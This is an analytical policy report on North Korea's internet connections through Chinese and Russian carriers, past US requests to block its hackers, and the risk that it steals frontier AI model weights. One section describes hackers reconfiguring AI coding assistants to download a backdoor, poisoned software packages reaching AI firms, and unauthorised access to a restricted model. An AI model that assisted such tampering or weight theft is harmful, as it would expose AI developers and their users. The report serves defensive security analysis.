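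North Korea's staff abroad could make such arrangements in several countries. Fortune (2025) describes teams of four or five IT workers in China, Russia, Nigeria, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. A team could rent a server in one of these countries or buy one and keep it in an office. Buying one would avoid the need for a hosting company, but an eight-chip server draws around 10 kilowatts, is loud and has to come from a dealer.

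China has more power at this point than Russia. The smuggled hardware that Daily NK describes comes from China, so Chinese police and customs officers could act against the dealers and the shipments. Russia struggles to obtain advanced chips itself, and a former South Korean diplomat cited in The Moscow Times (2025) believes it lacks the domestic capacity to supply those needed for advanced AI research. Russia could still shut down North Korean customers' servers on its territory, including any behind the address ranges in Khasan and Khabarovsk.

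These controls are stronger than control over the links, but China and Russia are not the only countries that have them. Even if both governments searched every data centre they could reach, North Korea could rent computing power in a third country or use that of a company it had hacked. Shutting down one machine also destroys only one copy of the weights, and others may remain on staging servers and drives.

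### What is known about attacks on AI companies

Nobody has publicly reported a North Korean theft of a frontier model's weights. The copying that governments have documented is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six companies in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires many accounts and questions, but the original weights never leave the company that developed the model.

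The absence of a reported theft is only moderately reassuring, because a company can have a model copied without noticing, and one that does notice may keep quiet. Still, the known incidents suggest that North Korean operators often get into technology companies but seldom seem to be looking for models.

In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) attributed 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions into the technology sector to Famous Chollima, its name for a group of North Korean fake IT workers. In an interactive intrusion, a person operates the victim's systems directly instead of relying on malware. The figure covers technology companies in general, not AI laboratories specifically, and CrowdStrike said the purpose was to raise money. It blamed groups linked to China for stealing AI technology.

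In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, Conant and Tilley (2025) used data from Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, to follow more than 130 false identities through over 6,500 job interviews at more than 5,000 companies. Interviews at companies working on AI had risen markedly since mid-2023. Particle News's summary of the data gives about 50 of these interviews in 2025 up to the time of the study. Conant and Tilley thought the workers were probably applying opportunistically as AI companies hired more people. At most 10% of candidates in the whole sample reached a second interview, though the sample covers only a small part of the scheme.

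Some workers who were hired did take technical data. According to the US Department of Justice, IT workers in one scheme gained access to export-controlled military data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. One of their associates abroad had remote access between January and April 2024. The case is a precedent for a fake employee reaching secrets at a company that works on AI, but the contractor was not a frontier laboratory and the Justice Department did not mention model weights.

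The closest that suspected North Korean hackers are known to have come to a leading AI laboratory was through shared software. On 31 March 2026 hackers published infected versions of Axios, a free package that developers use to fetch data over the internet. One of OpenAI's automated systems downloaded and ran an infected version. That system had access to the certificate that Apple computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the hackers had probably not obtained the certificate, and it found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) by the news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the package.

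The compromised software had millions of users, so the hackers may not have been aiming at OpenAI. CrowdStrike blamed the attack on a North Korean group it calls Stardust Chollima. In August it added that the group had slipped a malicious component into 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI applications. Anyone who poisons such software will eventually reach companies that hold valuable models, even if they didn't plan to.

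In another case, hackers used AI tools to target cryptocurrency. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group broke into cryptocurrency organisations and changed the settings of their AI coding assistants so that they downloaded a backdoor.

Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, published in April 2026, explains why this could change. It argues that North Korea could profit from a frontier model without competing in AI, because a 20–30% gain in productivity would let the same hackers carry out more cryptocurrency thefts. It offers no calculation for that range, but the incentive is plausible. The article responded to outsiders' unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected partners. They got in through a contractor's access and by guessing the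 model's online address from the names of earlier models. The suspects were apparently hobbyists, not North Koreans.

The Mythos case also shows that a hacker can use a model without copying it. Using stolen access produces only a little encrypted traffic, which a carrier would find even harder to recognise than a file transfer. But the AI company can revoke that access once it finds out, so stolen weights stay useful for longer.

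### How weight-security work ranks North Korea

People who work on protecting weights usually rank attackers by skill and resources. The common scale has five security levels and comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, written before the software attacks of 2026. Newer work keeps the levels and adds engineering detail. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that the highest level has to stop operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with budgets of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of anything public.

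North Korea fits only part of the definition, which names no countries. It has the money, having stolen more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone. It has also shown patience, since Recorded Future describes months of targeting before the Bybit theft. But its publicly known methods are fake interviews, infected coding tests and poisoned software packages, which work very well against companies with ordinary defences but don't suggest expertise years ahead of everyone else's. Its technique is probably somewhat below the top level, though its best tools may not have been detected.

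The laboratories would still be vulnerable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and the group behind the SL5 standard does not aim to make its highest level achievable until 2028 or 2029.

One of the standard's main measures is a limit on bandwidth at the laboratory. The computers with direct access to the weights would sit in a separate enclave whose outgoing connection is physically too slow to transfer the weights in a useful time. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte would take 93 days to leave, or about 13 days at the compression level that Brown and colleagues tested, so the laboratory would have to account for compression when setting the limit. Such a limit slows the first copy leaving the laboratory, wherever the hackers are, and an AI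 company can impose it without Chinese or Russian cooperation.

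## The record of requests to China and Russia

The United States has made one publicly known request for China to block North Korean hackers, in December 2014, when China Unicom carried nearly all of North Korea's internet traffic. No similar request to Russia has become public.

### What Washington asked for after the Sony attack

American officials approached the Chinese embassy in Washington on 18 December 2014, a day before the FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony. *U.S. seeks China’s help to block cyberattacks from North Korea* (Nakamura and Fifield, 2014) reported that the officials asked China to block North Korea's access to routers and servers in China, expel the North Korean hackers living there, and press Kim Jong Un's government to stop attacking American companies.

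The first request was for denial, which China could have met in full by having China Unicom refuse Star JV's routes. It could also have done much less, such as blocking a few Chinese servers that the hackers used as relays. The second request, expulsion, targeted hackers in China whom cutting off Star JV would not have affected. Sending them home would have made them dependent on China Unicom's line, so the first two requests would have worked better together than separately. The third request left Beijing to decide how to apply pressure.

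One US official wanted "a blocking action, something that would cripple their efforts", according to Business Standard's *US asks China to help rein in Korean hackers*, a reprint of a New York Times story. The US had also contacted Singapore, Thailand and Bolivia, where the hackers had used servers. By some accounts, American officials hoped to build a computer version of the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which states cooperate to stop shipments of nuclear materials and other weapons. But hackers can reroute traffic much faster than smugglers can reroute a ship. Officials also recognised that they needed Beijing's agreement, because blocking North Korea's access would impinge on Chinese sovereignty.

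### How Beijing answered

The first reply came from China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in a phone call with US Secretary of State John Kerry on 21 December. China Daily's *China against all forms of cyber attacks, cyberterrorism* (2014) reported that Wang opposed anyone using facilities in another country to attack a third. The next day the ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, repeated this and said China needed "sufficient evidence" before drawing a conclusion. According to Shine, a Shanghai news site, Hua also offered the international community "constructive cooperation" based on mutual respect and trust.

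On 23 December Hua called reports of Chinese help in the attack "irresponsible" and told Washington and Pyongyang to talk to each other, according to China Daily's *China calls hacking allegations irresponsible* (2014). The next day she asked all sides to show restraint and said China would judge only on complete facts, according to China Daily's *China urges restraint over alleged Sony hacking* (2014). In these replies China neither accepted nor refused the three American requests, and The Diplomat's *China Ignores US Call for Cooperation on North Korean Cyber Attacks* found no sign that it was considering them.

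The phrase about facilities in another country left one possible opening. Segal, in *Will China Pressure North Korea on the Sony Hack?*, thought it probably referred to the North Korean hackers reportedly working from a hotel in Shenyang. In June 2013 China had endorsed a report by a group of UN experts, under which states should try to stop non-state actors from using their territory for unlawful computer activity. Segal did not expect China to close the hotel soon, but thought it might have been hinting to Pyongyang that it could. Closing it would have partly met the second request. There was much less reason to hope that China would meet the first, because hackers in Pyongyang were using North Korea's own connection, even though it ran through China.

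If China blocked anything, the effect was limited. Shields, the FBI agent in the Park case, found hackers still using Star JV's addresses a year after the request, almost certainly through China Unicom. This evidence doesn't rule out that China privately warned Pyongyang or quietly expelled a few people.

### Why the Commission's staff expected no help

On 14 January 2015 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a staff report on the case. Wilson (2015), in *China’s Position on the Sony Attack*, noted that Beijing had still not publicly responded to the request and thought it unlikely to cooperate, for three reasons:

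- Cooperation on cybersecurity was at a low point. China had suspended a joint working group in May 2014, after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies.
- China had not accepted that North Korea was responsible. It had also declined to blame the North in 2010 for sinking a South Korean naval vessel and shelling a South Korean island.
- Chinese censors were limiting reports of the Sony attack, which would be odd if the government were preparing to condemn North Korea or act against it.

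All three reasons concern China's willingness to act. Wilson did not doubt that China had the technical means, and he described China Unicom as a crucial conduit for nearly all of North Korea's telecommunications.

The first reason soon weakened somewhat. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that each country would cooperate with the other's requests to reduce malicious cyber activity coming from its territory. This gave Washington a formal basis for repeating its request, but there is no public sign that it did. The third reason was always the weakest, since a government can censor the news and still have a carrier quietly block some addresses.

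The second reason has held up best. A closer precedent than the two from 2010 was a 2013 attack on South Korean banks, which hackers carried out through China. James Lewis, a cyber policy expert, told Nakamura and Fifield that the Chinese had denied any knowledge or involvement but "weren't doing anything to stop this".

American diplomats avoided calling the approach a failure. At a congressional briefing on 13 January 2015, Sung Kim, the State Department's envoy for North Korea, credited China with condemning malicious behaviour in cyberspace. He said China had done a great deal on North Korea and "can do more", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The North Korean Threat* (2015). He planned to visit Beijing later that month, but his opening statement did not mention China Unicom or the request to block access.

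### The Russian link and the crisis of 2017

In 2017 the United States concentrated on North Korea's trade and banking. After the North's sixth nuclear test, pressure on its Chinese business partners rose quickly:

- On 11 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2375, which banned most joint ventures with North Korea.
- On 21 September Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13810, which allowed the US Treasury to sanction foreign companies that traded with North Korea and to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system.
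- On 28 September China's commerce ministry ordered North Korean joint ventures and other businesses in China to close by early January.

Star JV's first route through TransTeleCom appeared on 1 October, a day after the reported end of the US Cyber Command operation against North Korean hackers. Both the crisis and the operation gave North Korea a reason to want another provider.

Still, the dates don't show why the link opened. The operation's earlier months could have prompted it, but its end hardly could have, because two companies can't set up a cross-border connection overnight. TransTeleCom registered the Khabarovsk address range labelled "KPOST-NET2" on 12 September, nine days before Trump's order. If that range was part of the same project, preparations had begun before the order and before the Chinese closures. TransTeleCom also had its 2009 agreement with North Korea's posts company,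 so the new route could have been a commercial upgrade that happened to be ready in a tense month.

The new link through Russia made the American request of 2014 much harder to repeat, because Washington would have needed to persuade Moscow as well as Beijing.

### Whether Washington asked Moscow

There appears to be no public record of the United States asking Russia to restrict TransTeleCom's link. Nakamura and Fifield wrote in 2014 that some of North Korea's telecommunications traffic went through Russia, but Russia was not among the countries that officials said they had contacted about the Sony attack. In his opening statement the next month, Sung Kim mentioned Russia's investment in North Korea and its support for denuclearisation, but not the internet.

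The lack of a public record is only modest evidence that nobody asked Russia. The approach to China was secret until officials described it to reporters. If diplomats had raised TransTeleCom with Moscow in 2017 without success, neither side would have had much reason to announce it.

Washington has asked Russia for help with other hackers. In 2021 Joe Biden publicly pressed Vladimir Putin to act against ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested alleged members of one gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the Americans' request. The cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks later. The arrests show that Moscow could respond to such a request when relations were better, but they involved criminals in Russia rather than a friendly government's internet connection.

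A government would have grounds to raise North Korean hacking with Moscow now. Meduza's *North Korean hackers linked to Russia suspected in Binance crypto exchange hack* (2026) cites a UN panel's finding from March 2024 that the Lazarus Group was "very active in the Russian Federation" and retained access to Russian systems. But this could equally describe hackers who had broken into Russian companies. It isn't evidence that the Russian government was sheltering them or that they used Star JV's link.

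### After the Binance theft

The theft from Binance in October 2026 led to a more general appeal. On 7 November the US State Department called on governments to work together against North Korean hacking and on all UN members to enforce existing sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). The quoted statement does not mention China, Russia or either carrier. It was a written answer to a question about coordinating sanctions with South Korea, so the department had no particular reason to discuss internet connections.

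A South Korean unification ministry official said on 5 November that the government had not begun discussing sanctions, according to The Korea Herald's *No talks yet on sanctions over N. Korea's alleged Binance theft* (2026). The foreign ministry separately said it was reviewing possible cyber sanctions of its own.

The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) describes another statement from the week of the theft, in which 11 countries and the European Union appealed for continued enforcement of UN sanctions. The statement also welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and the workers it sends abroad. It was probably not a response to the theft, since it was about the MSMT's earlier findings.

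The United States acted most directly against the stolen money. By 12 November the Justice Department had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion that cryptocurrency platforms had frozen (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). On 23 November it announced legal action to forfeit more than $1.1 billion, which can permanently take the assets from the thieves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned with American help at over $2.9 billion, nearly half of what the hackers took.

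Freezing coins required cooperation from exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies, but not from China Unicom or TransTeleCom. Washington could therefore quickly limit its losses without asking Beijing or Moscow for help. It would not have that option after a theft of model weights.

Beijing's answer was shorter than in 2014, when Hua offered constructive cooperation. Meng (2026), in *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？*, reported that a South Korean journalist asked the foreign ministry on 2 November about the FBI's accusation and about Trump's remark that he would discuss the theft with North Korea if the accusation was true. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China was not aware of the situation.

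Chinese and Russian state media reported North Korea's denial. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) reported Kim Yo Jong's complaint that the Americans blindly blamed her country for international cybercrime. RIA Novosti's *Пхеньян ответил на слова США о связях взломавших Binance хакеров с КНДР* (2026) reported that she called the accusation a provocation. Both articles report her statements rather than official Chinese or Russian positions, and the Russian government does not seem to have commented publicly on the theft.

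No government is known to have named either carrier in its response to the theft, or to have asked China or Russia to use the links to protect AI companies. How either country would answer such a request is therefore untested.

### Whether UN sanctions forbid internet transit

No Security Council resolution on North Korea expressly forbids a carrier from selling the country internet transit. The Council can order a cutoff under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which lists the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" among the measures it can impose. China and Russia could each veto such an order.

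Several existing sanctions come close to the links without clearly covering them:

| UN measure | What it forbids or requires | What it means for the links |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-venture ban (Resolution 2375, 2017) | Forbids joint ventures with North Koreans unless the sanctions committee approves them | Applies to Star JV's foreign partner, but probably not to a carrier that only sells it a service |
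| Equipment ban (Resolution 2397, 2017) | Forbids supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment | Makes it illegal to supply new routers, but not to carry traffic |
| Return of workers (Resolution 2397, 2017) | Required states to send home nearly all North Koreans earning income on their territory by December 2019 | Covers programmers in China and Russia, but not the links |
| Asset freeze (Resolutions 1718 and 2270) | Forbids making funds or economic resources available to listed organisations, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau | Might cover a line or addresses supplied directly to the bureau |

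The joint-venture ban looks the most relevant because Star JV is a joint venture. Resolution 2375 gave states 120 days, until 9 January 2018, to close existing ventures involving their nationals or on their territory. Thailand had that duty because Loxley Pacific is based there. There appears to be no public record of an exemption for Star JV, and it isn't clear whether Loxley Pacific still owns a share. If it doesn't, Star JV is no longer a joint venture and the ban no longer applies. North Korea could also have kept running the network alone, so even strict enforcement would not have cut either link.

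Resolution 2375 would cover China Unicom and TransTeleCom only if their arrangements with Star JV counted as a joint venture or "cooperative entity", a term the resolution does not define. An agreement to own equipment together or share profits might qualify, but an ordinary contract to carry a customer's traffic for a fee probably would not.

The ban also has exemptions that could help a telecommunications project. The sanctions committee can approve ventures case by case, especially non-commercial public infrastructure that makes no profit. The Egyptian company Orascom said in 2018 that the committee had allowed it to keep its stake in Koryolink, a North Korean mobile network. Star JV might have had a reasonable case for an exemption too, although a network that mainly serves officials is harder to present as a public utility.

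A separate exemption covers the railway from Khasan to Rajin (also spelled Najin), the route of TransTeleCom's 2008 fibre plan. It applies only to exporting Russian coal, so it would not protect a telecommunications venture there.

The asset freeze offers a stronger argument against some of the address ranges lent to North Koreans. Resolution 2270 defines economic resources as assets of every kind that might be used to obtain funds, goods or services. If TransTeleCom knowingly supplied a line in Khasan to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and hackers used it to steal cryptocurrency, a lawyer could argue that the line was such a resource. But nobody has publicly proved who the customer is, and no UN body seems to have ruled on this use of the freeze. The argument would be harder to apply to all of Star JV's traffic because ministries, news agencies and hackers share the connection.

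The duty to send workers home is much clearer. For North Korean programmers who earn money in China, it largely made the expulsions that the United States requested in 2014 a legal obligation. The MSMT's count of IT workers still in China suggests that Beijing has not fully met this obligation.

States have also accepted a weaker political commitment. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Chinese and Russian members agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Washington could cite this rule in a request about the links. But the rule is voluntary, and China or Russia could say it did not know what the encrypted traffic contained.

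### US measures against the two carriers

The United States can put pressure on a carrier without a UN ban. Executive Order 13810 allows the Treasury to sanction companies that operate in North Korea's information technology industry or export significant services to the country. A transit contract could arguably count as either. American rules allow ordinary telecommunications to and from North Korea, but this permission doesn't cover selling or leasing network capacity.

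Some members of Congress wanted to punish China for its role as early as January 2015. freekorea.us' *House Foreign Affairs Committee holds briefing; members demand tougher sanctions* (2015) reports that Representative Darrell Issa wanted sanctions on China for cyberespionage. He argued that China must have known about the hacking because it supplied all of North Korea's internet access over a narrow connection. A small connection is easier to watch, but that doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing recognised the Sony attack among its encrypted and relayed traffic. Daniel Glaser, a Treasury official, replied that the United States would hold Chinese entities accountable if evidence implicated them.

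Washington has since penalised China Unicom for reasons other than North Korean traffic. In November 2020 Trump banned Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon had linked to China's military, including China Unicom. In January 2022 the Federal Communications Commission revoked the right of the company's American subsidiary to provide telecommunications services in the United States. Its main grounds were that the Chinese government could control the company and use it to spy on or disrupt American communications, and that the subsidiary had not been candid with regulators.

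The best-known measure connected to TransTeleCom applies to its parent, Russian Railways. In February 2022, the United States restricted Russian Railways' access to American financing in response to the invasion of Ukraine. No US measure against TransTeleCom itself over its North Korean traffic appears to be public.

The Treasury has instead sanctioned companies that employ North Korean programmers. In September 2018 it sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar in China and its sister company Volasys Silver Star in Vladivostok, both of which North Koreans secretly ran. Sanctions on two small technology firms have few consequences for the United States, but China Unicom has hundreds of millions of customers and exchanges traffic with networks around the world. To justify acting against a carrier that large, American officials would probably want evidence that it had knowingly helped the hackers, and no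 such evidence is public.

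## Why neither government has used its link against the hacking

Neither Beijing nor Moscow has said why it leaves North Korea's connection alone, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from how the two governments behave. Analysts have offered several explanations, most of which could be true at the same time, but they imply different behavior. A government that merely thinks cutting the connection is useless would presumably still arrest hackers on its own territory, while one that values North Korea as a partner would probably leave them alone too.

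### Doubts that a cut would work

Chinese and Western experts have both doubted that disconnecting North Korea would do much. A commentary from SIIS, a foreign policy institute in Shanghai, judged that the outage of December 2014 had limited effect, even if it was part of an American punishment. Brooks (2016), in *Why China Needs to Rein in North Korea’s Hackers*, noted that North Korea had sent hackers abroad, particularly to China, to get around its poor network at home. When the Russian link opened in 2017, Bryce Boland of the security company FireEye told AFP that disconnecting the country had become "much more difficult", BusinessLIVE reported.

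If this were China's main reason, it should have been more willing to act before October 2017, when it could have taken Star JV offline on its own. The American request of December 2014 gave it an occasion to do so, but it took no visible action. China should also have preferred measures that reach the hackers where they work, yet it has kept admitting North Korean programmers. In late August 2025, a group of IT workers aged 20 to 30 crossed into the Chinese border city of Dandong after months of training in Pyongyang, according to a Daily NK story that The Insider relayed. Border officials could easily have turned them back.

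Russia could just as easily take back the address ranges in Khasan and Khabarovsk that Trend Micro linked to North Korean hackers, but there is no public sign that it has. Doubts about cutting the links may explain why neither government has done so, but they don't explain why neither has taken smaller steps.

### A partner worth keeping

Willy Lam, a specialist in Chinese politics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, offered a different explanation after the Sony attack. He argued in SecurityWeek's *China a Likely Factor in North Korea Cyber Prowess* that North Korea's hacking relied on Chinese hardware and software, and that China provided this support to keep some control over its neighbour. He said a hacking scandal would not make Beijing give up that position.

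American officials have described China's motives in much the same way. John Demers, then the Justice Department's head of national security, said in 2020 that China does not want North Korea to fail but does not want it to be "overly aggressive" either. According to South China Morning Post's *US accuses China of aiding North Korea cyber thefts*, Demers also accused China of helping to launder stolen money and inferred that it was probably sharing expertise and training. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* describes countries that host North Korean operations as sometimes appearing to tolerate or even support them out of shared interests.

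If this explanation is right, China would tolerate attacks on other countries but react when North Korea harms China itself. That fits well with a case from Shenyang, where Chinese authorities reportedly arrested a North Korean IT specialist in late April 2025 for stealing drone secrets. Linggong Kong, a researcher at Auburn University, described the case in Asia Times. The suspect apparently had links to North Korea's main missile development agency and belonged to a wider network in China, and Pyongyang reportedly recalled IT staff afterwards. Several Chinese websites carried the story, which suggests that the censors tolerated it, though some of the sites later deleted it. China's foreign ministry called the two countries "friendly neighbors" and did not deny the details.

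China can evidently act against North Korean technical staff when its own secrets are at stake. It used the police, who could reach someone whose traffic never passed through Star JV. It seems to have taken no further action, since the new group arrived in Dandong only about four months later.

WannaCry fits the explanation less well. Mozur and Perlez reported that the malware had crippled computers at Chinese universities, large businesses and local governments, and that China was among the biggest victims. Cheng Xiaohe of Renmin University told them that if North Korea was responsible, the attack "harms and threatens China". China Unicom still went on carrying North Korea's traffic. But in May 2017 it was unclear who was responsible, and the malware had spread to any vulnerable computer rather than targeting Chinese ones. Beijing was also reluctant to draw attention to its worsening relations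 with an old ally.

China's rivalry with Russia gives it another reason for restraint. Kong argues that Beijing sees North Korea's growing closeness to Moscow as a challenge to its position as North Korea's main patron. Punishing Pyongyang over American losses could push it further towards Russia. Relations between China and North Korea have improved since the Shenyang arrest, and Xi Jinping visited North Korea on 8 June 2026 and agreed to more exchanges, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Using the internet link as leverage now would put that improvement at risk.

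Russia's need for North Korea is more immediate. According to Kong, Russian forces in Ukraine were firing about 10,000 shells a day by 2024, half of them from North Korea, which also sent 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers. In June 2024 the two countries promised to aid each other if either was attacked. In September 2026 they opened the first road bridge across their border, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Because Russia depends on North Korea's help, it has little reason to quarrel with North Korea over the hacking of an American cryptocurrency exchange.

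The war doesn't explain why Russia didn't act between 2017 and 2022, though, and Russia was unsympathetic to American complaints well before that. After the Sony attack, Russia's foreign ministry spokesman, Alexander Lukashevich, called American threats of revenge and appeals to condemn North Korea "absolutely counterproductive and dangerous", according to a survey of foreign reactions by the Rising Powers Initiative. The war has probably made Russia more reluctant than it already was.

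It is still unclear how far either government goes beyond tolerating the hacking. Margin Research's *The Fake IT Worker Triangle* (2025) treats the authorities' involvement as an open question that Western governments need to answer before deciding whether to press Pyongyang through Beijing or Moscow. If officials aren't paying attention, evidence and persistent requests might persuade them to use the links, but if they share in the proceeds or the intelligence, they would lose something by helping.

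### Fear of instability

China supports North Korea's economy partly to prevent a refugee crisis and partly to keep a buffer between itself and the American troops in South Korea, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Arrest of North Korea Spy Reveals Cracks in Xi-Kim Alliance*. Analysts often cite these concerns to explain why Beijing refuses to put more pressure on Pyongyang.

Fear of a North Korean collapse explains China's caution over food and fuel well, since Kong puts China's share of North Korea's official trade at about 98% in 2023. It doesn't explain the internet link well, because a cut would barely affect ordinary North Koreans and so would be very unlikely to send refugees across the border. If fear of collapse decided these matters, China should find the internet one of the safest things to cut. But in 2017 China ordered North Korean joint ventures in the country to close while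 China Unicom kept the connection running, which is roughly the reverse.

A narrower concern, that North Korea would retaliate, is more plausible. An outage would mainly affect senior officials, who might respond with a missile launch or a border incident. Kong reports that China fears North Korea's weapons tests could provoke American military action or start a regional arms race. But North Korea has had outages of more than a day without any known retaliation against its neighbours, so retaliation would be a concern mainly if the cut were long.

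### Rejecting the attribution

China's official objection has been about evidence. In 2014 its foreign ministry asked for sufficient proof that North Korea had attacked Sony, and *Awaiting word from China on Sony hack* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) cited experts who thought it too early for Beijing to reach a conclusion. Segal noted a Bloomberg report that China would start its own investigation, but no findings appear to be public.

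China's inaction does not seem to result from weak evidence. The 2018 complaint against Park Jin Hyok traced malicious activity to particular North Korean addresses over several years, but China is not known to have changed its policy afterwards. When a reporter asked about the Binance theft in 2026, its foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. China also needs American evidence less than most countries do, because its own carrier handles the traffic. China Unicom could check a list of addresses and times against whatever records it had kept.

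Beijing has a clearer interest in rejecting the American method of attribution altogether. In August 2026 the United States seized internet domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used against American infrastructure. China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong" (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). If China accepted an FBI finding about North Korea, it would be harder to dismiss the next one about Chinese hackers. New evidence alone therefore probably won't end Beijing's demand for proof.

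In 2014, however, Washington could hardly have shown Beijing some of its best evidence, because that evidence came from spying on Chinese networks.

China also wanted something in return for any help against North Korea, and it had received nothing. Segal notes that in October 2014 the senior Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi told John Kerry that the United States should take "positive actions" before talks on cyber issues could resume. Segal thought this probably referred to the American indictment of five Chinese officers.

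### What a live link is worth to intelligence services

The United States has used the Chinese route into North Korea for spying. In January 2015 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had broken into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world. Starting in 2010, the agency also worked through connections in Malaysia that North Korean hackers favoured, and entered North Korean systems directly with help from South Korea and other allies. It then planted software to track what the hackers' computers were doing. A Pentagon (2015) email reproduces the story.

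At first the agency was mainly interested in North Korea's leadership and nuclear programme. It shifted its attention to the hackers after their 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters, which knocked out almost 50,000 machines. Officials called the system an "early warning radar", and it helped convince Barack Obama that North Korea was behind the Sony attack.

The NSA's access to North Korean networks did not provide warning of the attack on Sony. The agency should have been able to see the first malicious emails to the company in early September 2014, but they looked like any others. Investigators realised only later that the hackers had stolen a system administrator's login and spent two months mapping Sony's network. In early November James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had dinner in Pyongyang with the head of the Reconnaissance General Bureau and did not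 mention Sony. CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015) also reported that officials made the connection only after the attack.

The Americans had software inside the hackers' own computers, which reveals far more than a carrier's traffic records, yet they could only identify the culprit and did not stop the theft. This is a discouraging precedent for protecting model weights, because thieves could copy the weights several times before investigators knew who had taken them.

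A complete cut would have ended much of this surveillance. The Register noted in 2017 that it would also deny the United States a route for attacking North Korea. But preserving the link can't have been Washington's overriding concern, because the United States asked China for a block in 2014, while the surveillance was under way, and flooded the hackers' servers itself in 2017. The link's value to the United States is a reason to prefer narrow measures over a total cut, but a weaker reason to ask for nothing.

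China also has reason to keep its link open so that it can monitor North Korea's hackers. Jang Sae-yul, a former North Korean army programmer who defected, said that Bureau 121, the North's main hacking unit, had a group assigned to China. A connection through a Chinese carrier would help a Chinese intelligence service track what this group was doing. If China Unicom disconnected Star JV, most of the traffic would move to TransTeleCom, so China would lose sight of it and Russia would see more. If TransTeleCom disconnected Star JV instead, Russia would lose sight of the traffic and China would see more.

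Nobody outside the two governments can test how much this matters, because a carrier that copies traffic for an intelligence service looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. If records from either carrier were used in a court case or joint investigation, they would be evidence of monitoring, but none seem to have appeared.

### The precedent of disconnecting a country

China and Russia may also dislike the idea of a carrier taking another country offline at Washington's request. Both have long disputed sanctions and telecommunications with the United States, and either could imagine being the next target. No official in either country appears to have given this reason, so it is an outside interpretation.

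A concern about setting a precedent for cutting off a state would explain why China and Russia are reluctant to withdraw Star JV's routes. It hardly applies to smaller steps, such as arresting a hacker in Shenyang or cancelling a customer's contract in Khasan, which are ordinary law enforcement.

China does not always object to cross-border cuts either. The day after Thailand cut off the scam compounds in Myanmar, Xi met the Thai prime minister and praised Thailand's strong measures against telecoms fraud. Many of the victims were Chinese. The compounds belonged to criminal groups rather than a government, which is an important difference, but the case suggests that China cares more about who suffers from the crime than about keeping every connection open.

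### The case that Beijing should act

Brooks, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in February 2016 that reining in the hackers would serve China's own interests. North Korea had just tested a nuclear weapon, and Wang Yi had told Kerry that China would not support more sanctions. Kerry wanted a response that would be effective without punishing ordinary North Koreans. Brooks thought action against the hackers could meet both conditions.

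Brooks argued that China must have known hackers were using its networks. Public reports had traced attacks to them, including a December 2014 intrusion at a South Korean nuclear power operator that led to an internet address in Liaoning, the province bordering North Korea. China had also endorsed the principle that states should not let hackers use their territory to damage other countries' critical infrastructure, and had repeated it to the United States, Britain, Germany and the G20. In December 2015 Xi had demanded that governments keep legal and political control over the networks on their soil, which he called "cyberspace sovereignty". Brooks concluded that a government claiming this control also had a responsibility to use it, and that doing so would make China's promises more credible and reduce the danger on the Korean peninsula.

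Most of this argument concerns hackers working in China, and it is persuasive about them. The principle applies less clearly to the link. When an operator in Pyongyang attacks a company through China Unicom, the hacking starts in another sovereign state and Chinese equipment only carries it. China could say that cyberspace sovereignty obliges it to respect North Korea's network. It could also use the wording of its commitments as an excuse, since the 2013 UN text that Segal quotes refers to "non-State actors", whereas the Reconnaissance General Bureau is part of a government.

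The later UN rule covers only acts that a state knowingly allows, but CSIS stresses that a state is expected to take feasible steps once an affected country notifies it. A victim could therefore make it harder for the Chinese government to claim ignorance by sending it a list of addresses and times. Bae's article describes the commitment as politically binding. But few states have been held to account for breaking it, so China would risk little by ignoring the notice.

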